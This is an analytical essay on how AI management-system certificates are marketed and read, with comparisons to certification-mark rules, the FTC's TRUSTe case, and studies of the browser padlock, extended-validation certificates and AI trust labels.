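ServiceNow, another business software company, tells customers in its announcement about the benefits of "using certified AI services". A footnote on the same page limits the certificate to the management system that supports its AI, and gives the version and date of the statement of applicability. A careful buyer can therefore correct the claim, but many readers will never reach the footnote.

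When Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, it correctly said that the certificate covered its AI management system. It was looser about what the certificate showed, hoping it would give partners and the public further assurance "of our strong commitment to AI safety". A company that submits its risk processes to an outside audit may well be more committed to safety than one that refuses, so the certificate is some evidence of commitment, but the auditor did not measure how strong that commitment is.

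### The rules on marks and wording

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already prohibits some of this. A certifier must have rules for the use of its mark, and the mark and the text beside it must leave no ambiguity about what the certifier has certified. A client may not put the mark on a product or its packaging, or use it "in any other way that may be interpreted as denoting product conformity". The client also may not put the mark on a laboratory's test report, so Larkfield could not add its management-system badge to the results of a chatbot test.

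The rules also cover plain text. The certifier's contract must forbid the client from making misleading statements about its certification or implying that the certifier has certified a product, service or process. The client must amend its advertising if the certifier reduces the scope, and withdraw it if the certifier withdraws the certificate. Jitterbit's sentence about its platform is hard to reconcile with these terms, even if the certificate's scope includes Harmony.

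The standard was plainly written with physical goods in mind. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) deals with tomato cans and milk bottles. The accreditors agreed that a manufacturer could not put the certification mark on a bottle, but could print a statement there if it referred to the management system and not to the milk. Certifiers' rules differ. NQA (2022) lets American clients put its marks on packaging if it is clear to everyone that only the management system is certified.

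Software often has no packaging. If Larkfield displays the badge on the page where patients open its chatbot, a certifier has to decide whether patients might read it as a claim about the chatbot. Some probably would, but the standard gives no test for how many readers must be misled.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17030, covers the marks themselves. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17030:2021* (2021), it sets general requirements for issuing, protecting and controlling third-party marks, which can be logos, QR codes or other machine-readable codes. It applies to marks for products, services, people, processes and management systems, so a mark that meets the standard is not necessarily about a product.

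For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and Auditdata's certificate includes this notice. People who read the certificate are the least likely to need the notice, but the standard does not require it on the badge.

### Certifiers' own publicity

Certifiers repeat these rules to their clients, but some also supply wording that undermines them. In its kit, A-LIGN forbids clients to use the badge in a way that implies a product is certified. But its suggested social media posts describe ISO/IEC 42001 certification as validating a company's "commitment to critical security standards to protect and secure client data". That description suits an information security certificate much better than an AI management one, so a client that copies the post claims a different property from the one certified.

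Amtivo, a certifier, tells clients that certification covers their management systems and that they should not use it to endorse products. But its *Press Release Template* includes a statement that the client is dedicated to "upholding the highest standards" in whatever field the certificate covers. A company either meets the requirements of a management-system standard or doesn't, so passing an audit doesn't show that its standards are the highest.

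Some certifiers also appear in their clients' announcements. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* first describes a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite language models, then quotes an IBM vice-president who calls it certification "for our flagship Granite models". The article also quotes the chief executive of Schellman, which carried out the audit, praising IBM's "commitment to building AI responsibly". Schellman may not have approved the rest of the text, but readers could easily assume that it had.

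ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the information that certifiers give to clients and the market, including advertising, to be accurate and not misleading. An accreditor could therefore examine the marketing templates as well as the audits. But certifiers have a commercial incentive to let clients advertise more boldly, because that makes certificates easier to sell.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

Consumer law can apply directly to certifiers. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to show they met certain standards for handling personal data, and it promised to recertify each company every year. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the annual review was meant to identify changes in a company's privacy policy or business model, and to confirm that the company still complied with outside requirements such as the US law on children's privacy. Without the review, a seal might reflect a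 website's practices from several years earlier.

In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had done the review, and the fault was TRUSTe's rather than theirs for reading too much into the seal.

The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review.

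The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or which companies take part in its programmes. The order binds only TRUSTe, but other certifiers that write publicity for their clients can learn from the accusation about its nonprofit status, because the FTC held TRUSTe to account for a description that appeared on other companies' websites.

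US law prohibits deceptive commercial practices in general, so the FTC did not need a special law on certificates. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. TRUSTe had made a specific promise that could be checked against its records. A claim that an AI platform is certified is similarly easy to check against the certificate. It would be much harder to prove that a company's "commitment to AI safety" was false.

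### Who enforces the rules

For most misleading claims about management-system certificates, the certifier is the first to act, if anyone does. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of training slides from an American accreditor, lists the possible responses: asking for a correction, suspending or withdrawing the certificate, publishing the offence or going to court. The certifier must act on misuse, but the standard lets it choose how, and the company it would be acting against is its own customer.

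Certifiers differ in how they check for misuse and what penalties they threaten. Intertek requires its auditors to check at every visit how clients use certificates and marks. This is better than waiting for complaints, but if visits are a year apart, a misleading press release can win a lot of business before the next one. Schellman's *ISO 27001 Certification Marketing Guidelines* reserve the right to suspend or withdraw a certificate if a client "purposefully" makes incorrect references to it. A client whose marketing department misunderstood the audit could plausibly argue that its mistake was not deliberate.

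Outsiders cannot easily find out how often certifiers use these powers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to publish their procedures and to disclose a certificate's status on request, but not to count the corrections they demand. It also treats most information about clients as confidential.

Customers can complain, but complaining to ISO, the organisation named on the badge, is not very effective. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it directs complaints to the certifier. If a complainant cannot identify the certifier, ISO offers to help the parties talk but does not guarantee a resolution. MasterControl did not name its certifier in its July 2025 release, so a reader disputing the wording would first have had to ask MasterControl for the certificate.

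Public criticism can get a misleading claim removed more quickly. Hunt reports that DigiCert, a certificate authority, was still advertising a green address bar showing the website owner's company name about two and a half years after Chrome and Firefox announced they would stop displaying it. Hunt criticised the page on Twitter, and the image was gone a day later. DigiCert had also added new advice on spotting fake websites, which Hunt found misleading too.

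## How users read the browser padlock

The padlock indicates only that the connection is secure, but most people think it means more. Researchers have tested whether the padlock makes people more likely to buy from an unfamiliar shop or fall for a fake website.

### What people thought it meant

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues, who worked at Google, surveyed 1,880 Americans aged 18 to 64 who had used Chrome in the previous week. They recruited participants through a website that pays for small tasks and gave each one $0.85 for about six minutes' work.

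At the end of the survey, the researchers displayed the padlock and asked respondents to choose its meanings from a list. Of the respondents, 74% chose "the website is secure", 70% chose "the connection to the website is secure", and 51% thought it was safe to enter data. Only 11% gave the correct answer, which was the secure connection alone. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, so they partly understood the padlock but read too much into it. The remaining 30% didn't expect a secure connection but did expect something else, such as protection from phishing.

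This is a strict way of counting, because someone who ticks "the website is secure" may mean only the connection, and a list of plausible answers encourages people to tick several. An earlier study with open questions, *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), got a more favourable result. Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 733 Chrome users who had just visited a site with a green lock what the lock meant. Only about 3% wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy, though 36% mentioned security too vaguely to interpret. The respondents were also unusually well informed, since many had found the survey through technology news sites. The true share of people who think the padlock means a site is trustworthy is probably well above 3%, but it's hard to say by how much.

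### Shopping with and without a padlock

Earlier in the survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues had shown respondents a picture of an unfamiliar but legitimate online shop, as it would look in Chrome on a phone or desktop computer. They randomly varied the icon beside the web address. One group saw the padlock, another a "tune" icon, which resembles a pair of sliders and usually stands for settings, and a third saw no icon.

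Respondents said whether the shop seemed trustworthy and secure, and whether they would probably continue with their order. They also explained their assessment in their own words, and a researcher tagged every explanation that mentioned the padlock or its absence. Phone and desktop users gave similar answers.

| Icon | Would continue with the order | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it | Would continue, among the rest |
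|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | about 63% (calculated from the other figures) |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

The researchers assigned the icons at random, so the padlock very likely caused the difference between 74% and 50%. The difference between 89% and 63% is weaker evidence, because people who had already decided to buy may have mentioned the padlock to justify their decision.

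The last column shows that people who didn't mention the padlock were about equally willing to buy whichever icon they saw. Nearly all of the difference between icons came from those who did mention it. Without the padlock, most of them would have abandoned an honest shop. One wrote that the website "isn't trustworthy because there isn't a lock symbol before the URL". These results are the best evidence against removing the padlock, since they suggest honest businesses could lose customers.

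People who misunderstood the padlock were also more likely to trust the shop. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it correctly. Even 75% is high, probably because the shop looked professional. Most respondents judged the shop by its appearance, structure or content.

People may not act the way they say they would in a survey. Felt and colleagues describe an experiment by Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) in which participants had to log in to their bank over an unencrypted connection, without the usual security indicators. None withheld their passwords. The participants may have felt obliged to finish the task, but the result suggests that many people who would object to a missing padlock in a survey would not notice its absence when logging in to their bank.

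### The effect of more accurate information

Clicking the padlock in Chrome opened a panel called Page Info, which showed connection details and controls for things like cookies. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked respondents where they would click to learn more about the shop's trustworthiness. Half of the padlock group chose the padlock. Only 6% would have checked the web address, which is the most likely place to spot an impostor.

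The researchers then showed everyone a picture of the panel, which stated that the connection was secure. Willingness to buy rose in all three groups. Among people who had mentioned the padlock or its absence, the share willing to buy rose from 89% to 94% in the padlock group, from 21% to 78% in the tune group and from 17% to 78% in the group with no icon.

Some of this increase was justified. People who noticed the missing padlock had often concluded that the connection was insecure, and they learned from the panel that it was secure. But the panel contained no information about whether the shop would deliver the goods or misuse their card details. It also made the padlock group slightly more willing to buy, even though they had already seen a sign that the connection was secure. On desktop computers, respondents most often picked out the certificate information as helpful, although their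 comments suggested that they didn't understand certificates well.

Respondents chose the padlock's meanings after seeing this panel, where they could read that the *connection* was secure, yet only 11% limited the padlock to that. The researchers did not ask the question beforehand, so the panel may have helped a little, but it left most of the misconceptions in place. Accurate text can reassure people without teaching them what it covers. AI badges that link to a scope statement carry the same risk.

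Von Zezschwitz and colleagues nevertheless recommended explaining connection security in a panel, because it has more room than an icon. This is sensible if the aim is to explain the connection. But the only shop they tested was honest, so we can't tell from the survey whether the panel would help people avoid a dishonest shop or would make them more likely to buy there too.

The researchers also warned that their percentages may not apply to real browsing. Respondents looked at still images and had no money at stake. The survey prompted them to think about trustworthiness, which people rarely do when shopping. A real shopper who wants the product might continue even if the padlock is missing.

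### Phishing sites with padlocks

In the early years of the web, people had some reason to treat the padlock as a sign of honesty. Felt and colleagues note that valid certificates were once too hard for typical phishing sites to get, so a site with a padlock was less likely to be a fake. That rule of thumb stopped working as certificates became free and automatic.

The security company PhishLabs found that 25% of phishing sites used encryption, and so displayed the padlock, in the third quarter of 2017. Engadget's *Half of phishing sites trick you into thinking they're 'secure'* (2018) reported that the share had reached 49% a year later. By early 2021 it had levelled off at 83%, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) from the anti-phishing industry group APWG. In 2023, Chrome's security team said that "nearly all" phishing sites used encryption.

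Some phishers don't need to apply for a certificate. Digital Transactions, a trade publication on payments, reported that criminals were hijacking other people's websites to launch attacks over HTTPS. If a hijacked site already has a valid certificate, visitors see a padlock based on the legitimate owner's certificate.

The type of certificate doesn't separate honest sites from fraudulent ones very well either. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset for phishing research, includes scans of both kinds of site. Excluding free hosting services, Let's Encrypt, which provides certificates for free, had issued the certificates in 68% of the phishing scans and 38% of the harmless ones.

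These figures show that phishers use HTTPS, but not that the padlock helps them deceive anyone. In March 2018, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested this by sending a fake security alert to 266 IT staff at their university (*The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, 2019). The email told recipients that their device might have been compromised and that they had to log in to keep it on the campus network. It linked half of the staff to an encrypted HTTPS copy of the university's login page and the other half to an unencrypted HTTP copy.

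The researchers analysed 247 emails after removing data from people who seemed suspicious or were playing with the link. Among recipients who opened the email, 72% of the HTTPS group visited the page, compared with 60% of the HTTP group. Among those who visited, 68% of the HTTPS group and 56% of the HTTP group entered their login details. The paper's abstract gives 58% for the HTTPS group, but its table shows 32 people out of 47, or 68%. Neither difference was statistically significant. If HTTPS had no effect, a difference in visits at least this large would occur about 17% of the time.

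The difference in visits also nearly disappears when visits are measured as a share of all emails sent, at 38% for HTTPS and 37% for HTTP. The HTTPS rate looked higher as a share of opened emails because the researchers recorded fewer opens in that group, 65 out of 125 compared with 75 out of 122. The share who gave up their login details was 26% for HTTPS and 20% for HTTP, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

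Ma and colleagues called their results "merely suggestive". Von Zezschwitz and colleagues later cited the experiment as finding that more people fell for phishing with HTTPS indicators, without mentioning that the differences weren't significant. A larger experiment might still find a real effect, especially among people who know less about security than IT staff. The evidence is good that people misunderstand the padlock and that phishers use it, but only weak that it makes phishing more successful.

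### How Chrome removed the padlock

Google first responded by redesigning the padlock. Felt and colleagues tested eight shapes in five colours on 1,000 people and found that no icon was clearly best at indicating a secure connection. The lock and the shield did about equally well, and the researchers kept the green lock because people had already learned to look for it. For unencrypted pages, they replaced a white page symbol with a circled exclamation mark. Chrome adopted the new icons in 2016.

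In a separate test, they paired the icons with short labels and found "secure" and "https" the most promising for the green lock. One question was how safe people would feel about "the current website". A label that accurately described the connection could score well on this question by making people feel safer about the whole site, a misreading that later worried Google.

Google also began to emphasize warnings more. The Chrome team's Chromium Blog (2016) cited studies showing that users don't see a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often. From January 2017, Chrome would label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and Google planned to extend the label gradually to all unencrypted pages.

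In May 2018 Google announced that Chrome would phase out its positive indicators. It would drop the word "Secure" from beside the lock that September, and eventually show no mark at all on secure pages. Emily Schechter, a Chrome product manager, wrote in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) that users "should expect that the web is safe by default". This claim was itself too broad, because encryption had made the connections safer but not the websites.

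The padlock lasted another five years. In 2021, Google announced an experiment that replaced it with a more neutral icon for some Chrome users. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reported that users in the experiment opened the site controls more often and didn't express any confusion. In the survey, by contrast, fewer people had clicked the tune icon (40%) than the padlock (50%). But the survey had asked people to look for evidence of trustworthiness, whereas people using a browser may open the controls to change a setting.

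The same post announced that the tune icon would replace the padlock in Chrome 117, due in September 2023. By then more than 95% of pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, so the padlock no longer distinguished one site from another. The Chrome team thought the tune icon did not imply "trustworthy" and was more obviously clickable. They kept a lock inside the panel, next to the connection information. The team planned to remove the padlock entirely on iPhones, where users couldn't tap it.

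The live experiment gives some reassurance that removing the padlock would alarm fewer people than the survey suggested. Survey respondents were comparing the new icon with one they had seen for years, and that comparison should matter less as they get used to the change. But Google published no figures from the experiment in its announcement and did not report whether users became better at recognising dishonest sites. Users may have stopped misreading the padlock but started relying more on how professional a site looks.

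Since October 2026, Chrome has also asked users for permission before it connects to a public website without encryption. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can overlook the "Not Secure" label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Google could interrupt people this way because unencrypted sites had become rare. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The warning concerns only the connection, so a phishing site with a valid certificate does not trigger it.

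## Why the extended-validation indicator went unnoticed

Many people saw the padlock and assumed it meant more than it did. For more than a decade, browsers also displayed an indicator on websites with an extended validation (EV) certificate, but hardly anyone looked at it. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green and showed the owner's name. Chrome and Firefox later put the company's legal name and country beside the web address.

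### What EV was meant to do

The EV indicator was meant to protect people partly by being absent from fake sites. A criminal who copies a bank's login page can get an ordinary certificate for a lookalike domain, but no CA should issue them an EV certificate in the bank's name. A customer used to seeing that name beside the address was supposed to notice it was missing and leave. This required the customer to remember that the bank's site normally shows a name, look for it, and know what its absence means.

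The CA/Browser Forum's guidelines list identifying a site's owner and enabling encryption as the main purposes of EV, and fighting phishing as a secondary one. They disclaim any assurance about the owner's honesty or safety, and they do not promise that the company is actively doing business, so someone can set up a company mainly to get a certificate for it. While the guidelines were still in draft, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, warned on MozillaWiki that EV does not mean "secure" or "safe".

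In an article by Keenan for a retail magazine, a product marketing manager at VeriSign, a CA that sold EV certificates, compared the green bar to a traffic light: "it turns green and you go". But in February 2008, the security publication Dark Reading reported a survey in which 70% of shoppers did not understand the green bar (Wilson, 2008).

### Early laboratory studies

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as real or fraudulent. Some of the fakes used a web address that looked nearly identical to the real one. Others displayed a picture of a browser window inside the page, so the address bar the user saw was part of the fake. The extended-validation indicator did not help people spot either attack.

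Some participants had first read a help file about the browser's security features. According to the paper's abstract, which Metzger (2007) posted to a cryptography mailing list, reading the help file made them more likely to accept both real and fake sites when the browser gave no phishing warning.

Phillip Hallam-Baker of VeriSign replied, in a message quoted by Staikos (2007), that the attack was on Internet Explorer's display and not on the concept of EV certificates. The certificates were still accurate, but ordinary users would never see the verified name without a display, so CAs could not promise to protect them without taking the display into account.

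Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring User Reactions to Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, tracked the eye movements of 28 people, mostly students, as they looked up prices in online shops. In a test version of Firefox 3, the indicator was a small clickable area beside the address, and none of the participants noticed it. The researchers had also designed a more prominent button with up to three green lights. Fifteen people noticed it and three used it in deciding whether to buy, but nobody clicked it. Participants who never looked at any security indicator spent only 4.3% of their time looking at the browser outside the web page.

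The study was small and tested an unusually subtle indicator in a browser that most participants didn't normally use. Chrome's later EV display was bigger, and its users had years to get used to it.

### The Chrome field experiment

In a Chrome experiment from 15 to 28 January 2019, Thompson and colleagues compared users with and without the extended-validation (EV) display. Those without it still saw a padlock on EV sites, but no company name. If the company name helped people decide whom to trust, those who lost it should have become more cautious about submitting forms or using their saved credit cards.

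| Behaviour on EV pages | With EV display | Without it | 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome suggested them | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
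| Information panel opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The intervals rule out a large effect on most of these behaviours. Removing the display is unlikely to have prevented more than about three form submissions per 1,000 page visits.

The information panel opened when users clicked on the EV display or the padlock. Users with the EV display opened it about 12 times as often, but rarely went on to view the certificate's details. They did so in about 2.2 of every 100,000 page loads, compared with 1.7 for users without the display, a difference that could be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people clicked on the large label either by accident or out of curiosity, though the researchers could not tell which.

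The experiment's one important weakness as a test of phishing is that all the sites were genuine and had the correct address. If a careful user noticed that the name was missing, checked the address and carried on because it was correct, the researchers would have counted that user as unaffected. On a fake site with an obviously wrong address, the same check might have exposed the fraud. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people may have reacted in ways the study didn't measure, such as by using a throwaway password.

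The results for individual sites are slightly more favourable to EV. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, five had statistically significantly fewer visits from users without the display. After the researchers corrected for 60 comparisons, only one difference remained significant, at a site with 14.3 visits per user without the display and 18.6 with it. They call the effect small because users vary widely in how often they visit, but the site's owner would probably care about losing 23% of visits. However, the researchers could not adjust these counts for how much each person browsed overall, and EV pages made up 6.18% of page visits in both groups. They did not name the site, so outsiders can't investigate further.

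### Surveys with the wrong country

Thompson and colleagues could not ethically or practically show millions of people false information in their browsers, so they used surveys to test whether people would notice it. They showed 592 Americans a picture of PayPal's login page and 650 people in Britain a picture of HSBC's. The EV display named the right company, but some people saw the correct country code beside it, while others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil, or no code.

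The country did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in. In every group, at least 79% felt very or somewhat comfortable. At most 8% of the Americans and 5% of the British in any group said something was odd about the country. One who did notice wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

When people explained why they did or didn't feel comfortable with the page, only about 1% cited the EV certificate. Far more mentioned the padlock or other signs of encryption, their familiarity with the company, or how the page looked. They would probably pay less attention when logging in for real, because nobody would have just asked them about the page.

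A separate survey of 595 people compared two versions of Apple's Safari browser. The older one replaced the web address with the company's name, while the newer one showed the domain in green. Respondents' comfort again did not differ significantly between the two. But among the Americans who gave reasons, 13% of those shown the company name were uneasy because they couldn't see the address, compared with 4% of those shown the domain.

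### Accurate certificates with misleading names

Users who did read the company name could still be misled. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payments company, a Delaware corporation. About 48 hours later Comodo, a large CA, issued an EV certificate for Carroll's company. According to an account quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018), Carroll spent less than an hour and about $177 on the process.

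Every statement in the certificate was true. Carroll's company existed, had that name and controlled the website. The certificate also contained details distinguishing it from the other Stripe, but browsers displayed only the name and sometimes the country, which was the United States for both. Safari was worse because it hid the address. *12th December 2017* (Willison, 2017) quotes Carroll as saying that an attacker would not even need a convincing domain.

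James Burton registered a British company called "Identity Verified". His *Final part of phishing with EV* describes how Comodo issued a certificate in that name within hours. A visitor who saw "Identity Verified" beside the padlock would easily mistake it for a message from the browser that the site had been verified.

The CAs were unsure what to do about such certificates. Comodo CA, later renamed Sectigo, revoked Carroll's in March 2018, at least four months after issuing it. Yet Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* describes the holder as a legal business entity. GoDaddy issued Carroll another certificate and revoked it within hours. When Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another CA had certified the Kentucky company, Ryan Sleevi replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines.

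Comodo apologised to Carroll but soon revoked Burton's certificate too, because its staff thought users could easily misinterpret the name. Burton objected that the certificate was accurate and that he had not misused it. He was right about the certificate, but Comodo was also right that users could misread the name. The guidelines required CAs to check whether a name was genuine, but a genuine name can still mislead people when a browser displays it on its own.

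Giving each name to only one company would be a difficult fix. Burton points out that a firm that paints stripes on pavements could reasonably call itself Stripe and should be able to get a certificate. DigiCert (2018), another CA, described a check that compares each new applicant's name with the EV certificates it has already issued. This can catch an impostor only if the better-known company is already a DigiCert customer. Genuine names can also look wrong. The personal finance site mint.com displayed "Intuit Inc.", so a cautious customer who didn't know who owned Mint might have left the real site.

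### The CAs' evidence that EV worked

VeriSign commissioned a study with much better results than the independent ones. The research firm Tec-Ed studied 384 online shoppers in January 2007. According to a summary by Hallam-Baker (2008), all of them noticed whether a site had the green bar, and 97% were likely to share their card details on sites that had it, compared with 63% on sites that didn't.

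Egelman (2008) pointed out that Tec-Ed had told participants about the green bar in advance. According to the script, the site's owner had gone through extra steps "to prove they are a secure site". In Egelman's own study, none of 60 participants noticed the EV indicator. The Tec-Ed script also gave the bar a meaning that the EV guidelines exclude. The Tec-Ed study therefore suggests people will respond to a green bar if told it means "secure", which is a good reason to worry about how CAs explained it.

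Hallam-Baker also cited sales figures from VeriSign's customers, including an 11% rise in transactions at DebtHelp. At least one of VeriSign's case studies compared shoppers whose browsers supported EV with shoppers whose browsers did not. People with newer browsers may have newer computers and more money to spend, so they might have bought more anyway. Keenan mentions a split test in which shoppers who could see the green bar generated 13% more sales. That would be stronger evidence if the test assigned shoppers at random, but he does not say how it chose them.

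In a 2018 survey that Sectigo published, nearly two thirds of participants said they would probably make a financial transaction on a site with an EV display, while only 15% said so about the same site without one. But participants saw the two versions side by side, which made the difference hard to miss. Someone on a phishing site does not see the genuine site next to it.

### The CAs' case against removal

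When Google and Mozilla announced that they would move the EV display, the PKI Consortium, an industry group of certificate authorities, published a reply titled *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019). The reply's best evidence was that phishing sites rarely have EV certificates. In research from RWTH Aachen University, EV certificates made up 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites and 7% of those on harmless sites. A separate study of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites found none with EV.

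These figures suggest that a site with EV is less likely to be a phishing site. They don't show that displaying EV protects anyone, because established companies may be more willing to pay for it. The absence of EV was a poor warning because 93% of the harmless sites did not have it either. The absence of an AI badge would also be a poor warning if most honest vendors had not bought one.

Sectigo sponsored another study, by Georgia Tech, and advertised the result as a 99.987% likelihood that a site with EV is not associated with common forms of online crime (Sectigo's *study finds 99 percent probability that websites with company branded address bars*). Most websites have no link to such crime, so the figure means little without the corresponding figure for sites that have no EV certificate.

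The PKI Consortium expected phishers to avoid EV even if more users came to trust it, because CAs would revoke a fraudster's certificate and put the company on a shared list, making phishing more expensive. But Carroll had incorporated a company for $100, and a fraudster whose company was listed could register another under a new name.

The CAs also argued that users could learn to look for EV, just as people in cars notice when they aren't wearing a seat belt. The SSL Store, which resells certificates, conceded in *Re-Hashed* that EV depends on users noticing it, but similarly concluded that the industry should explain it better. The seat belt comparison is weak because almost every car has seat belts, while people routinely visited honest sites without EV. Better education might help some users, but the help file in Jackson and colleagues' study had made people more trusting of fake sites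 as well as real ones.

The PKI Consortium proposed a simpler display, with a green lock for sites with a verified identity and a black one for the rest. More people would probably have understood it, but they would have had to click the green lock to see the company's name, which is the main thing an EV certificate verifies. The group also wrote that EV assures users a site "is likely to be safe from phishing". Explaining the green lock in those words would probably have encouraged people to read it as a general sign of safety.

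The CAs had a stronger case when they argued that web addresses are a poor substitute. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a fake Google login page with a tinyurl.com address. When asked to identify the site, 85% answered Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, and none made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. They recommended warnings that interrupt users on suspicious sites, instead of signs that users have to notice.

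### Chrome and Firefox move the company name

Google announced on 8 August 2019, in O'Brien's *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (2019), that Chrome 77 would move the company name from the address bar to the panel behind the padlock. Mozilla announced the same change for Firefox 70 four days later. Chrome 77 was due on 10 September and Firefox 70 on 22 October. Safari had dropped the name the year before, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*.

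Google explained in the Chromium documentation that the display did not protect users as intended, took up space and could present confusing company names. The display also conflicted with the plan to stop marking secure connections as special. Google acknowledged that no single study proved EV displays completely ineffective or impossible to improve, but thought the research as a whole justified the change. Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) gave two further reasons: users had to notice that the display was missing on a malicious site, and different companies could have the same name.

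The PKI Consortium had argued that some users check who owns a site. Those users can still find the owner's name in the panel, but few others are likely to see it there. In the Chrome experiment, only 0.45% of users without the EV display opened the panel during the two weeks. CAs still issue EV certificates, and the August 2026 edition of the guidelines still allows for browsers displaying the owner's details "in a special manner".

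## How buyers and users read AI certificates

Researchers have asked people what the browser padlock means and counted the wrong answers. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of AI certificates. Most experiments on AI labels instead measure trust, which can rise by the same amount whether or not people understand the label. For example, a patient who trusts a medical chatbot more after seeing its certificate may have understood the certificate correctly, or may think it guarantees good medical advice.

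Polls suggest that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to companies assessing themselves, and even to direct government testing, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This preference is a reason to expect certificates to influence people, but it doesn't show that they know what auditors examine.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans, among other questions, how far testing an AI system can prevent its use for harmful purposes. Describing AI in human terms made little difference to the answers. But the 97 participants who read articles about severe dangers from AI had less confidence in testing afterwards, so people's confidence in testing can change in a single sitting. The questions were about testing in general, not any particular certificate.

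### Labels that raised trust

In an early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, whether the stakes were high or low. The interviewees liked the idea of labels, which eased some of their worries about privacy and data protection.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a fictional "trustworthy AI" label in three experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the label rated the system's competence about 0.95 points higher than those who didn't, and its goodwill and integrity 0.84 points higher.

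The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. Compared with no label, the short label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the long one by 2.63. The longer label named more topics but gave no information about how or when MyJob was tested. Similarly, the Chrome panel that described the connection made shoppers more willing to buy, although they learned nothing about the shop from it.

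However, these results don't show that participants over-read the label. The researchers told them that a system with the label met the criteria for trustworthy AI, so anyone who then trusted it more was relying on what they had been told. It would be more worrying if people reacted just as strongly to a certificate for a company's management processes, but the experiments did not include one.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, gave people even less information. A hundred German speakers rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, most of which had a red, yellow or green label. Pfeuffer told them that the colour showed how well a product met the Commission group's seven criteria, but deliberately did not explain where the thresholds lay or how the criteria combined into one score. There were no real thresholds, and Pfeuffer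 assigned the colours at random.

Trust and intention to use the products still rose sharply from red to green, and participants were willing to pay more for a product with a better colour. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to respond more strongly to the colours, so familiarity with AI did not make them more sceptical of a label with no stated method.

Pfeuffer's design probably exaggerated the effect. Each participant rated 16 products from unknown brands and had little but the colour to distinguish them, whereas someone buying a real fridge can also compare prices and read reviews. Sectigo's survey about the EV display had the same problem.

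### The robo-advisor experiment

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The check participants wanted most was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, but they understood seals for it the least.

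A label's wording may matter less than one might expect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made no significant difference to how people judged it in short scenarios.

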